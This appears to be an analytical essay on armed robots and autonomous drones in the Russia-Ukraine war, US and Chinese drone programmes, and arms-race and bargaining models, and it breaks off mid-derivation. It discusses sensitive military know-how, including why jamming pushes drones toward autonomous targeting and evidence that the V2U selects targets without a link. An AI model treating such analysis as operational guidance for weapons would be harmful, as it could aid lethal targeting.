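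*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying machine guns to kill five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines near Dobropillya. In July 2026, Ukraine's 123rd Brigade used an uncrewed boat to land an armed robot on the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of Black Sea coast. Special forces had gone ashore themselves when they raided the spit two years earlier. Ukrainian troops later sent 28 ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman, according to 24 Канал's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026), which also gives the October figures.

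### Operation Vivaldi

Between May and October 2026, Ukraine's Third Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, used robots as part of a much larger counteroffensive in the northern Donetsk region. The operation, called Vivaldi, had four phases and aimed to break up one side of a Russian pincer movement towards the "fortress belt", a chain of fortified cities that includes Sloviansk.

The Straits Times' *Operation Vivaldi* describes the fighting, drawing on interviews with six participants. Drones first struck Russian supply routes and command posts, and air defences shot down the reconnaissance drones that might have revealed the preparations. A diversionary attack drew Russian troops to the wrong part of the front. Remotely controlled ground vehicles then attacked Russian positions with machine guns, grenade launchers or explosives, while others cleared mines. Aerial drones hit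 dugouts too dangerous for people to enter first. Small groups of infantry followed, protected by jammers that disabled Russian drones.

The corps also used large bomber drones to drop wheeled robots full of explosives more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. UNN's *Ukraine used combat robots against the Russian army in Donbas* (2026) reports that the robots then moved "independently", searched for targets and attacked them. The robots carried cameras, and The Straits Times describes the ground vehicles in the operation as remotely controlled, so "independently" may only mean that no soldiers accompanied them, not that software chose the targets.

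Robots saved labour most clearly in mine clearance. They cleared more than 18 miles of routes, which would otherwise have taken two engineering companies several days, according to TechRadar's *Look, no humans involved!* (2026). Robots and their operators do about 60 per cent of all mine clearance in the corps' area. The Ukrainian military supplied these figures, and it also claims that its jammers disrupted more than 20,000 Russian drone missions.

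Ukraine regained 277 square kilometres, about 0.16 per cent of the territory that Russia occupies, and independent analysts who map the front have recorded these gains. Andrii Biletskyi, who then commanded the corps, also said that Russia lost about seven times as many troops as Ukraine, but no outsider has confirmed this. Even if he is right, the ratio does not show how many lives the robots saved, because the corps used them along with elite infantry, jamming, deception and long-range strikes.

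Christopher Tuck, a strategy expert at King's College London, called Vivaldi a significant but local defeat for the Russian attempt to outflank the fortress belt. Rob Lee, of the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute, noted that the area had fewer drones than some other parts of the front. Ukraine's commanders doubted that other units could easily repeat the operation.

### Jobs that still need people

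NC13's deputy commander says in Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* that ground robots struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can. This limits their use in holding ground. A robot with a machine gun can stop people from crossing open ground in front of it, but small groups of Russian soldiers often slip past the front and hide in houses. Kirichenko writes that soldiers then have to clear and hold the buildings. Robert Tollast, of RUSI, compares ground robots without soldiers to tanks without infantry support.

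The 45-day defence is some evidence against this view, but it was an easier task than most. The robot only had to cover a junction while drones overhead looked for the enemy. A robot can't search prisoners, check a cellar or talk to villagers. Even at Lyptsi, where the attack went better than its planners expected, Khartiia sent in infantry immediately.

The robots also need people to build, arm and repair them. NC13 runs a workshop near the front where soldiers prepare robots and fit them with explosives, and similar workshops have appeared all along the line. A soldier in Khartiia's robot platoon told United24 Media, "Lose one, build another." The platoon has its own technicians, who rebuild frames and solder repaired parts back into place.

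Steering the robots takes up the most skilled people. The Termit's 18 trips averaged about five hours each, and a supply robot needs an operator for most of that time unless it can drive itself. Operators are safer than infantry but are still targets. During Vivaldi, Ukrainian drone pilots hunted Russian ones. Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, attacks the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian crews depend on.

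Ukraine's commanders also want people to choose the targets. Zinkevych accepts some automation but says a human must always make the final decision, because software might malfunction or mistake a friend for an enemy. Mistaking a friend for an enemy is a risk whenever Ukrainian soldiers return at night through a junction that a ground robot is guarding.

Given these limits, the Third Army Corps' plan to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026 is ambitious. Meanwhile in Ukraine points out that this is the goal of one corps, not the whole army. Biletskyi has suggested that units could eventually need up to 80 per cent fewer infantry at the front, but the army would still need many of those soldiers as operators, mechanics and planners.

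In understaffed parts of the Ukrainian front, a robot often fills a gap that the army could not have filled with a person, so it replaces nobody. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that Ukrainian frontline units often have only 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have, and that analysts put the overall shortfall at 300,000. In some sectors, no more than 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres.

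### Why jamming and a shortage of pilots favour autonomy

Radio control gets weaker as a drone approaches its target, because it is then far from its pilot and close to the enemy's jammers. The power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot transmits with power *P* from a distance *d*, and a jammer transmits with power *P*′ from a distance *d*′, the drone receives the jamming more strongly than the pilot's signal by a factor of

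(*P*′/*P*) × (*d*/*d*′)²

If a drone's pilot is 10 kilometres away and a jammer with an equally powerful transmitter is 100 metres away, the jamming reaches the drone 10,000 times as strong as the pilot's signal. Better antennas and rapid changes of frequency reduce the effect of jamming, and a relay drone can retransmit the pilot's signal from closer. But the jamming still gets stronger relative to that signal during the final approach.

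Automated final guidance is the smallest change that solves this problem, and the pilot still chooses the target. The defender can respond by jamming the pilot's link further out, along with the satellite signals the drone navigates by. The drone then loses its link before the pilot has seen a target, so it needs software that can navigate by itself, for instance by comparing the camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. To hit anything whose location was not known before launch, it also needs software to find a target and decide to attack it. That software makes the drone an autonomous weapon, even though each change only dealt with the loss of a signal.

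Some drones avoid this sequence by unreeling a fibre-optic cable behind them. Jammers cannot affect the cable, so the pilot can choose and change the target until impact. Russia has used such drones widely, and according to Kirichenko they have pushed the most dangerous zone deep into the Ukrainian rear. However, the cable's weight means the drone can carry less explosive and cannot fly as long.

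Fibre solves the jamming problem but not the shortage of pilots. If each drone needs a pilot from launch to impact, an army with 1,000 pilots can't have more than 1,000 drones in the air. Suppose instead that a flight lasts 20 minutes and the pilot is needed only for the four minutes when he looks for a target and marks it. One pilot could then handle up to five drones in turn, if no two needed him at the same time. If software chose the targets as well, the number of pilots would no longer limit the number of drones.

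Russia faces this limit too, despite its larger army. Its draft strategy for unmanned aviation projects a need for nearly a million drone specialists by 2030, including civilian ones, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. To help meet that need, the government has added drone courses to schools and youth organisations. Training more people takes longer than copying software, but it keeps a person in charge of each attack.

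A link can also fail without enemy action. During Vivaldi, the Third Army Corps directed many of its drones through Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service. In October 2026, when the operation was largely over, Ukraine said that its use of Starshield had been abruptly restricted, and it was unclear who had given the order. The risk of losing a satellite link gives countries another reason to want drones that work without one.

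### Automated final guidance in use

The Molniya, a Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood, shows how simple the software can be. Volunteers first built the drone in garages, and early versions reportedly cost about $300. Once the operator has locked on to a target, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background. According to CSIS, the software cannot tell a tank from a truck.

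Every mass-produced version of the Molniya now comes with such basic AI functions. Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, against roughly 400 of the better-known Lancet, which costs about $50,000. This is good evidence that automated guidance has spread to ordinary weapons, though the launch figures do not show how often the software took over guidance or how often the drones hit their targets.

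Claims of autonomy beyond final guidance call for more caution. The Lancet's manufacturer reported strikes on fast Ukrainian boats, which suggested that the drone could complete such an attack by itself. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the drone moved more as if a human were piloting it. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times, described Ukrainian Hornet drones as locking on to targets and striking them "without human intervention". But a drone can lock on after a pilot has selected the target, so the description does not establish whether a pilot or the drone chose it.

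In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that Russian and Ukrainian drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator, for example to identify the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* similarly found that Ukraine's drones could recognise and track targets or fly the last part of the route automatically, but typically did not find, select and attack a target entirely by themselves.

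### What the wrecks of the V2U show

Russia's V2U is the strongest candidate for an exception. It is a small winged drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian military intelligence examined recovered V2Us in 2025 and concluded that they could search for and select targets using AI, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). They contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that can run an object-recognition model during flight.

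According to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, early V2U drones also had a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network, which let a human operator take manual control.

The main evidence for full autonomy came later in the year. CSIS reports that V2Us from June and July 2025 contained modems, while those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. Without a link, nobody could have chosen or approved a target after launch. This does not prove that the software chose one, because a drone without a link can also fly to fixed coordinates, but a drone meant only for that would have little use for a powerful computer and a recognition model. CSIS's conclusion that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat seems fair.

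CSIS's account of what the V2U's software recognises is less clear. It says the drone uses YOLOv5, an openly available recognition model, but picks out vehicles and people by contrast, shape and movement rather than by type. YOLOv5 normally labels each object it detects as, for example, a "truck" or "person". Either the Russian developers changed the model considerably, or the drone can distinguish types of target better than this description suggests.

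The claims about swarming are weaker still. Groups of six or seven V2Us have flown in formation and scattered when air defences hit one of them. CSIS infers that coloured markings on their wings may let each drone's camera recognise the others. In May 2025, according to CSIS, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. CSIS treats this as a decision by the drones, but V2Us recovered one and two months later still had modems, so an operator could have redirected the seven in May.

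Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian specialists, who have the wrecks but not the Russian developers' instructions. Ukraine also has an interest in drawing attention to a Russian weapon that may choose its own victims, and to the Western parts inside it. Any competent engineer could check whether the drone has a modem, but its behaviour in flight is much harder to reconstruct from the ground.

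### Armies with enough soldiers

Ukraine's shortage of men explains much of its enthusiasm for ground robots, but Russia, which has a far larger army, also uses them. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says its drone units destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026, according to Фраза's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). The ministry checks such claims against video. Russia also loses soldiers quickly and has its own reasons to save them, but the figure suggests that ground robots are useful to any army whose supply routes enemy drones can watch, even if its brigades are not short of soldiers.

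How useful supply robots are to other armies therefore depends heavily on the kind of war those armies expect. If their aircraft and air defences can keep drones away from the roads, trucks will carry far more than robots can. If not, the armies will lose drivers and stretcher-bearers, however many they have. Tollast is almost certain that other forces will find many uses for these systems, even if NATO does not fight quite as Ukraine does. Bidochko is more cautious about the labour that robots save. She considers it important, but thinks other countries can more readily copy other parts of Ukraine's experience.

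Unlike Ukraine, an army at full strength would also have enough people to operate and repair the robots without taking soldiers from the infantry. It could add the robots to its existing force and keep its soldiers for clearing buildings and holding ground.

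## Whether rival robot programmes amount to an arms race

Russia and Ukraine build robots because they are fighting each other. The United States and China are at peace, but both are preparing to build combat drones in large numbers. If each is doing so mainly because of the other, expansion by one could keep prompting expansion by the other. Either could slow down without waiting for its rival, however, if both are copying what worked in Ukraine.

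### The security dilemma

A state that buys weapons to protect itself usually cannot prove that it will never attack with them. A cautious neighbour then arms too, and the first state concludes that it was right to worry. Both spend more without becoming safer, even if neither wanted a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell a rival's defensive weapons from its offensive ones.

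Some robots pass that second test. A Sting interceptor can catch a Shahed but can't reach a distant city, so a neighbour has little to fear from a few thousand of them. Most robots are more ambiguous. The ground robot that held a Ukrainian road junction for 45 days could have used the same machine gun in an assault, and an uncrewed jet can patrol its own country's coast or strike another country's. Satellite images can show how many jets are on a runway but not what their software does, and an update can change that overnight.

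### Richardson's equations

Between the world wars, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson turned this spiral into a pair of equations. If *x* and *y* are the armaments of two states, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g* and d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's weapons, while *a* and *b* measure how much the burden of its own weapons restrains it. The terms *g* and *h* represent grievances and ambitions unrelated to the other side's arsenal, and are negative if a state is well disposed towards its rival.

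If the first state adds one weapon, the second will eventually add *l*/*b* weapons in reply, the point at which the extra burden cancels the extra fear. The first state then adds *k*/*a* weapons for each of those, so one full round turns one weapon into *kl*/*ab*. If *ab* exceeds *kl*, each round adds less than the one before and the race settles, with the first state at *x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*). If *kl* exceeds *ab*, each round adds more than the last.

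The table takes *k* = *l* = 0.3 and *g* = *h* = 1, and varies only the burden.

| Burden (*a* = *b*) | Weapons added after one full round, per extra weapon | Level at which each state settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.56 | 10 |
| 0.35 | 0.73 | 20 |
| 0.31 | 0.94 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1.44 | none |

If both states have settled at 10 weapons each and the burden then drops from 0.40 to 0.25, each has about 29 weapons after ten years and 62 after twenty. If the burden drops only to 0.31, the race still settles, but at ten times as many weapons for each state. Even with a low burden, the states may disarm. If *g* and *h* are −1 and the burden is 0.25, two equally armed states disarm if each starts with fewer than 20 weapons and race if each starts with more.

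Cheap replacement can push *a* and *b* down, since losing or scrapping a drone that costs a few hundred dollars is a small burden for a state. But drones also wear out. Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America’s Military Buying in 2026?* cites reports from Ukraine that a reusable small drone may last only 10 to 15 flights, or about 45 if used only for reconnaissance. Even in peacetime, the radios and software in a stockpile become obsolete. A state that keeps replacing its drones therefore faces a higher burden than the purchase price suggests. The Pentagon apparently has this in mind, because it plans to buy heavily at first and then slow down to avoid overproduction, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*.

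States also react late, because budgets and factories take years. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a delay to a more elaborate version of the equations and finds that a settled race can become unstable once the delay passes a critical value. The two states then go through repeated cycles of build-up, exhaustion, détente and new fear, which the paper calls a "chronic arms race".

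Nobody has good values of *k* and *l* for combat drones, because much of the spending is secret. An analyst can still use the equations as a guide and check whether each side's purchases raise the other's.

### American budgets and deliveries

Replicator was the Pentagon's 2023 plan to field thousands of attritable machines within two years. It had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline, according to Steckler's 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. Most of those delivered were Switchblades, which are expendable but far more expensive than the FPV drones Ukraine uses. The Army's 2026 budget documents price the larger model, the Switchblade 600, at $170,000.

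The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) has since absorbed Replicator. The group received $225.9 million for 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for 2027, 237 times as much. That comparison exaggerates the growth, because the new figure puts all the Pentagon's unmanned efforts under one heading for the first time. The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction*, published in the spring of 2026, puts the request for autonomous systems in the latest budget at more than $13 billion. Measured against that, the increase is about fourfold, if the two figures cover roughly the same things.

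Less than a third of the $53.6 billion would buy uncrewed machines. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) lists $16.9 billion for procurement, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for logistics under attack, and smaller sums for software, staff and training. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has spoken of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions in later years.

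Congress may not pay for this. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* places the whole $53.6 billion inside a $350 billion package that the White House wants to pass by reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Oliverio treats the $50 billion that Hegseth wants through reconciliation as separate from the $53.6 billion, but the two may well overlap, so adding them could count the same money twice. The Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the $350 billion bill is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). President Trump has urged the Senate to act at once, but Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill* calls the prospects tenuous, with few working days left before control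 passes to the Democrats.

The Senate committee's bill would provide $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, about 12 per cent of the request. It includes an extra $3 billion for DAWG, which would still be 13 times the group's 2026 budget.

The United States is still far from buying drones on the scale that Ukraine uses them. The Army asked for $726 million for small drones in 2026, up from $98.4 million the year before. One line in that request would pay for 3,000 cheap FPV drones, in 500 sets of six. By Steckler's figures, Ukraine deploys about 9,000 drones a day, so it would use up those 3,000 in eight hours.

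The Pentagon has reorganised faster than it has bought unmanned systems. In July 2026 Hegseth created a single manager for these systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which needs legislation and has a target date of 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

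### Chinese and Russian programmes

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed several drone models that could fly autonomously beside fighter jets. China is also developing ways for dozens of drones to coordinate an attack without human input, according to two US officials cited in The Indian Express. Neither the parade nor the officials' account shows how many such drones China has or how well they work. In 2016 a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison at the Zhuhai air show, but the drones destroyed a missile launcher only in an animated film.

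China's advantage in manufacturing is much better documented. Chinese companies dominate the world drone market and hold 90 per cent of the American commercial market, according to Steckler. The United States also depends on Chinese batteries and rare earths to build its own drones. In a long war, China's manufacturing advantage could matter more than a lead in any one aircraft.

Russia set out in 2014 to make 30 per cent of its combat power autonomous by 2025. An armed ground vehicle it tested in Syria in 2018 lost its signal and missed its targets. Russia now builds millions of uncrewed systems a year, but most are FPV drones that depend on their pilots' skill. It has not achieved much of the autonomy it planned, although the V2U and later versions of the Lancet show that it is still trying.

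### From a Beijing parade to an Ohio factory

The best-documented case of one side reacting to the other began with that parade. After seeing the Chinese drones, Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for uncrewed combat aircraft was behind and pressed companies to speed up. In March 2026 the Californian company Anduril began building its Fury, a pilotless jet that flies with crewed fighters, at a new factory near Columbus, Ohio. A defence official cited in The Indian Express said production started three months early as part of an effort to close the gap with China.

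Anduril announced the factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade, and planned to begin production there in July 2026, according to Military Times' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026). The parade therefore did not lead to the decision to build the factory, but it may have brought production forward by about three months.

Anduril also had a commercial reason to hurry. That March, FlightGlobal's *Anduril begins production of YFQ-44A autonomous fighter at new Ohio factory* reported that the Air Force was about to choose between the Fury and a rival jet from General Atomics, and that the winner would get at least 100 orders. A company with a working production line would look like the safer choice. In June the Air Force gave contracts to both companies.

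An earlier start doesn't necessarily mean more aircraft. The Air Force wants 100 to 150 jets at first and 1,000 in the long run. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) describes a plan for more than 150 by the end of the decade. The Ohio line can build about 150 Furies a year, so it would need almost seven years to supply 1,000 by itself. The line finished its first Fury in July 2026. The site then had about 140 workers, while Anduril had promised 4,008 jobs, according to WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026).

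By September the Fury had flown alongside F-35 fighters, but Newdick (2026) notes in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of teamwork with them. In its first live-fire test, the Fury had launched an inert missile at a simulated target. Air Force officials insist that a person decides when it fires.

Other American programmes respond to third countries. The LUCAS attack drone is a copy of the Iranian Shahed, and Hegseth presented the Autonomous Warfare Command as a lesson from Ukraine. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) that smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition between great powers by showing everyone which weapons work. Rivals can then arm at the same time without reacting to each other.

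### Why American output lags behind the announcements

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes eight kinds of barrier: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units and human oversight. Bureaucracy caused much of the trouble in Replicator. The programme had no budget line of its own, so the Army, Navy and Air Force supplied the money and made it use their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the Switchblade, and then one office managed the aircraft while another managed its munition.

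Culture can stop a unit from using a machine it already has. From 2014 the Army paired its Apache attack helicopters with an ageing reconnaissance drone, the Shadow. The drone took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that the helicopters handled easily, and some units left it at home when they went to war. The Army still kept the pairing until 2025. Steckler's squadron won an award for top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

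American factories also pay far more for parts and labour. Weapons makers in the United States are not allowed to use Chinese components, and one manufacturer told Steckler that this makes a drone "literally 100 times more expensive" to build. American workers earn about ten times as much as comparable workers in Ukraine. Old equipment also stays in service for political reasons. Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, to pay for something better suited to a battlefield full of jammers.

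Autonomy is harder to fit into a cheap drone than into an expensive one. The best object-recognition models that run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions. Steckler expects adequate autonomy for an aircraft like the Fury fairly soon, but thinks small drones still need significant breakthroughs. The United States could therefore end up with many cheap drones that people steer and far fewer large autonomous ones.

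Soldiers also have to trust the result. During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Testing can build that trust, but it takes time. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013 and was not ready for operations until 2019, while Ukraine can approve a new drone in two weeks. Once in service, an armed aircraft still has to wait for permission to attack. American pilots recall waiting about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

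LUCAS shows that the barriers can be overcome. A company with perhaps fifteen employees won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and its drone was flying in combat less than a year later. But the drone copied a proven design, which removed much of the uncertainty.

Steckler wants the Pentagon to keep testing and human oversight but modernise them, because soldiers will not use weapons they don't trust. He expects an all-out war with a country like China to remove most of the other barriers, although new factories and training would then come too late for the opening battles.

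In Richardson's equations, such barriers add to *a*, the burden that slows a state's arms build-up. If a war scare removed them, *a* would fall suddenly, and a race that had looked stable for years might become unstable. Steckler's evidence comes from interviews and individual programmes, so it can't show how large that fall would be. It also covers only one side, and China may face different obstacles.

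### The dispute over the term

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, begins *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) with "There is no AI arms race." Political scientists usually reserve the term for rivals that drive each other to increase military spending unusually fast. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre puts AI at roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He prefers the term "adoption competition", in which the winner is the country whose organisations make the best use of a technology available to everyone.

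His model is industrialisation. In 1790 Europe had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent and China 6, according to an extract from the article published by CNAS (2021), and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. Adopting steam and steel across their whole economies gave them military power that no contest over a single weapon could have given them. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, makes the same point by saying that nobody talks about "an electricity arms race". CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that profit drives the leading AI companies, most of which don't build weapons, and that analysts cannot agree on how to measure who is ahead.

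This is a good argument about AI in general but a weaker one about robots. Electricity has thousands of civilian uses, whereas defence ministries buy attack drones for war. Scharre's article also predates the current budgets. The $53.6 billion request is about 3.7 per cent of the $1.45 trillion the administration wants for defence in 2027, but if Congress approved it, funding would rise fourfold in a year, which would be unusually fast.

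Total spending can also hide a build-up, because a country could add thousands of robots on a flat defence budget by buying fewer expensive weapons. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, would consider giving up some "exquisite weapons" to buy cheap autonomous ones if the reconciliation money fails. One PAC-3 missile costs as much as about 100 drones priced like a Shahed.

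Officials' beliefs also matter. Hegseth has said that military AI "is going to be a race", and Lawfare quotes him as accepting "the risks of imperfect alignment" between people and AI for the sake of speed. Scharre considers the belief in a race dangerous even if it is wrong, because a country that holds it may skimp on testing and deploy unsafe systems. The Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent in May 2025, though this may have had nothing to do with China.

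The United States and China are clearly competing over combat drones, but evidence that each side's purchases raise the other's is missing. The Ohio factory is one small American reaction. How Beijing responds to American programmes is much less clear, so calling the competition an "arms race" is more a prediction than a description.

### How the balance of attack and defence changes with numbers

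An arms race is more dangerous if the extra weapons help attackers more than defenders. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of ground invasion and hacking to show that growing investment by both sides in the same kind of fighting favours the attacker at first and the defender later. A thinly held border has gaps, so a slightly larger invading force gains a lot. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, the attacker has no gaps to exploit.

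The same logic can apply to drones. Suppose a border has ten gaps in its radar coverage. The attacker's scouting drones find each gap with probability *p*, and the defender's patrol drones find and close each one with the same probability. The chance that the attacker knows of a given gap and the defender has missed it is *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance that the attacker has at least one way in is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰. When both sides have few drones and *p* = 0.1, that chance is 61 per cent. With more drones and *p* = 0.5, it rises to 94 per cent. When both sides have so many that *p* = 0.99, it falls to about 10 per cent.

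Mass raids are different because the attacker can send everything to one place. If 600 drones attack a city that can stop 500, 100 hit it. If both sides double their numbers, the hits double to 200. Interceptor drones have too short a range to help the next city, so the defender needs enough of them everywhere.

Whether the defender can afford that depends on price, and a Sting costs about a seventeenth as much as a Shahed. For the cost of the raid, the defender could station enough Stings to match it at each of 16 cities if every interceptor hit its target, or at eight if half did. Russia can choose from far more than eight targets, but the defender keeps the drones it doesn't use, while the attacker's are gone after one night. The calculation fails against the jet-powered Shahed, which a Sting cannot catch.

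A build-up might eventually make attack harder if both sides buy interceptors, but probably not if both buy long-range attack drones. Kempkey and colleagues similarly write that the effect of faster military AI competition on the risk of a great-power war depends partly on whether the new technology favours attack or defence. Even if large numbers of robots favour defence, both countries would first have to pass through the middle stage of the build-up, when an attack is most likely to succeed.

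### Whether arms races cause wars

Researchers have not shown that arms races in general cause wars. The strongest statistical claim that they do came from Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which studied 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

Critics pointed out that Wallace had counted the world wars many times, once for each pair of countries that fought. Paul Diehl counted differently in 1983 and found that only about a quarter of disputes after a mutual build-up led to war, and that most of the wars in his data did not follow such a build-up. Among the famous cases, Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914 and then fought, but the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and never fought each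 other directly.

Even a strong correlation between arms races and war would leave the cause uncertain. Governments that expect a war buy weapons for it, so the same quarrel can produce both the race and the war. Failing to arm is also risky. The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that a state that wants only security may be right to join a race if attack has the advantage over defence, or if a new technology is making its existing weapons obsolete. Taiwan might reasonably see cheap drones as such a technology.

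An arms race could cause a war by giving a state a reason to strike before its rival's new weapons arrive. Announcing weapons long before delivering them increases that risk. Through Replicator, the United States gave China two years' notice of thousands of drones but produced only hundreds, and Hegseth is now promising millions. A rival that believes him has a reason to act before the drones that might deter it are built.

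## Whether fewer dead soldiers make war more likely

Voters often turn against a war when their own soldiers die in it, so a government that can attack with robots risks less opposition at home. If such governments start more wars, robots could make the world more dangerous even without an arms race. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) makes this case in detail.

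### The political cost of attacking

If autonomous weapons replace soldiers, the argument goes, fewer of the attacker's soldiers die, so the leader who ordered the attack faces less anger at home. Some attacks that would have been too unpopular then become politically possible. Remotely controlled weapons would have the same effect if their pilots are far enough away. The effect does not require superhuman AI, but it grows as the technology improves, because better machines can take over more of the soldiers' jobs.

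Robot armies could lead to more deaths even if the robots never malfunction or commit atrocities. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume, optimistically in their view, that autonomous weapons will kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. Total deaths could still rise if there are more wars. Suppose a country fights one war a decade, which kills 10,000 people. If robots halve the deaths per war but the country then fights three wars a decade, 15,000 people die.

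An attacker with a robot army may lose almost nobody against a much weaker opponent, so a war of aggression meets less opposition at home. The defenders can no longer wear the invader down by killing its soldiers. Two equally strong powers still have good reason to avoid all-out war, because each could do the other great damage. The danger between them comes from small clashes, perhaps over a disputed island, that both governments consider acceptable because only machines are at risk. Any of these could grow into a larger war.

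Fewer soldiers on the battlefield also means fewer witnesses. The public may not hear about war crimes, and leaders may not hear that the robots performed badly. A government could therefore go to war overestimating its own machines.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that dominance in a new military technology can increase small conflicts and terrorism. They do not test whether robots have this effect.

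### Fearon's bargaining model

War destroys lives and money, so two states should both do better by agreeing in advance to roughly the outcome they expect from fighting. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that any explanation of war between rational states must show why they fail to reach such a deal.

Suppose states A and B are dividing a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*. The war costs A an amount *c*ᴀ and B an amount *c*ʙ, both measured as shares of the territory's value. On average, A gets *p* − *c*ᴀ from a war and B gets 1 − *p* − *c*ʙ. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share lies between

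*p* − *c*ᴀ and *p* + *c*ʙ

If *p* is 0.6 and each side would lose 0.2 by fighting, any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.8 is better than war for both. Suppose the territory is divided equally. A has no reason to attack, because war is worth only 0.4 to it and it already has 0.5. If robots then cut A's loss from fighting to 0.05, war is worth 0.55 to it, and A will no longer settle for half.

So far this supports Simmons-Edler and colleagues. The balance of power has not changed, but A now does better by attacking. However, B can still avoid the war by giving up some land. Both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.55 and 0.8 to war, so if B hands over a tenth of the territory, A has 0.6 and no reason to fight. In this model, lower losses from war by themselves lead to threats and concessions, which are bad for B but would not appear in a count of wars.

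The fall from 0.2 to 0.05 is only an illustration. A state that invades with robots still has to pay for them, and it risks sanctions and missile strikes on its cities. Fearon also measures costs relative to what a state could win, so the same losses weigh less when the prize is bigger.

He also treats each state as a single decision-maker. He considers it very important that leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, but he leaves this out of his model. When the model is applied to robots, *c*ᴀ should measure the harm to the leader who decides. Robots would reduce that harm most where voters or rivals can punish a leader for casualties. They would matter less to a dictator who can already ignore casualties.

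### When a cheaper attack leads to war

War becomes possible in the model if A does not know how much B would suffer from fighting. Suppose A makes a single demand, which B must accept or fight. A knows only that *c*ʙ is somewhere between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely. If A demands *p* + *y*, B fights whenever its cost is below *y*, which has a probability of *y*/0.4. On average, A then gets

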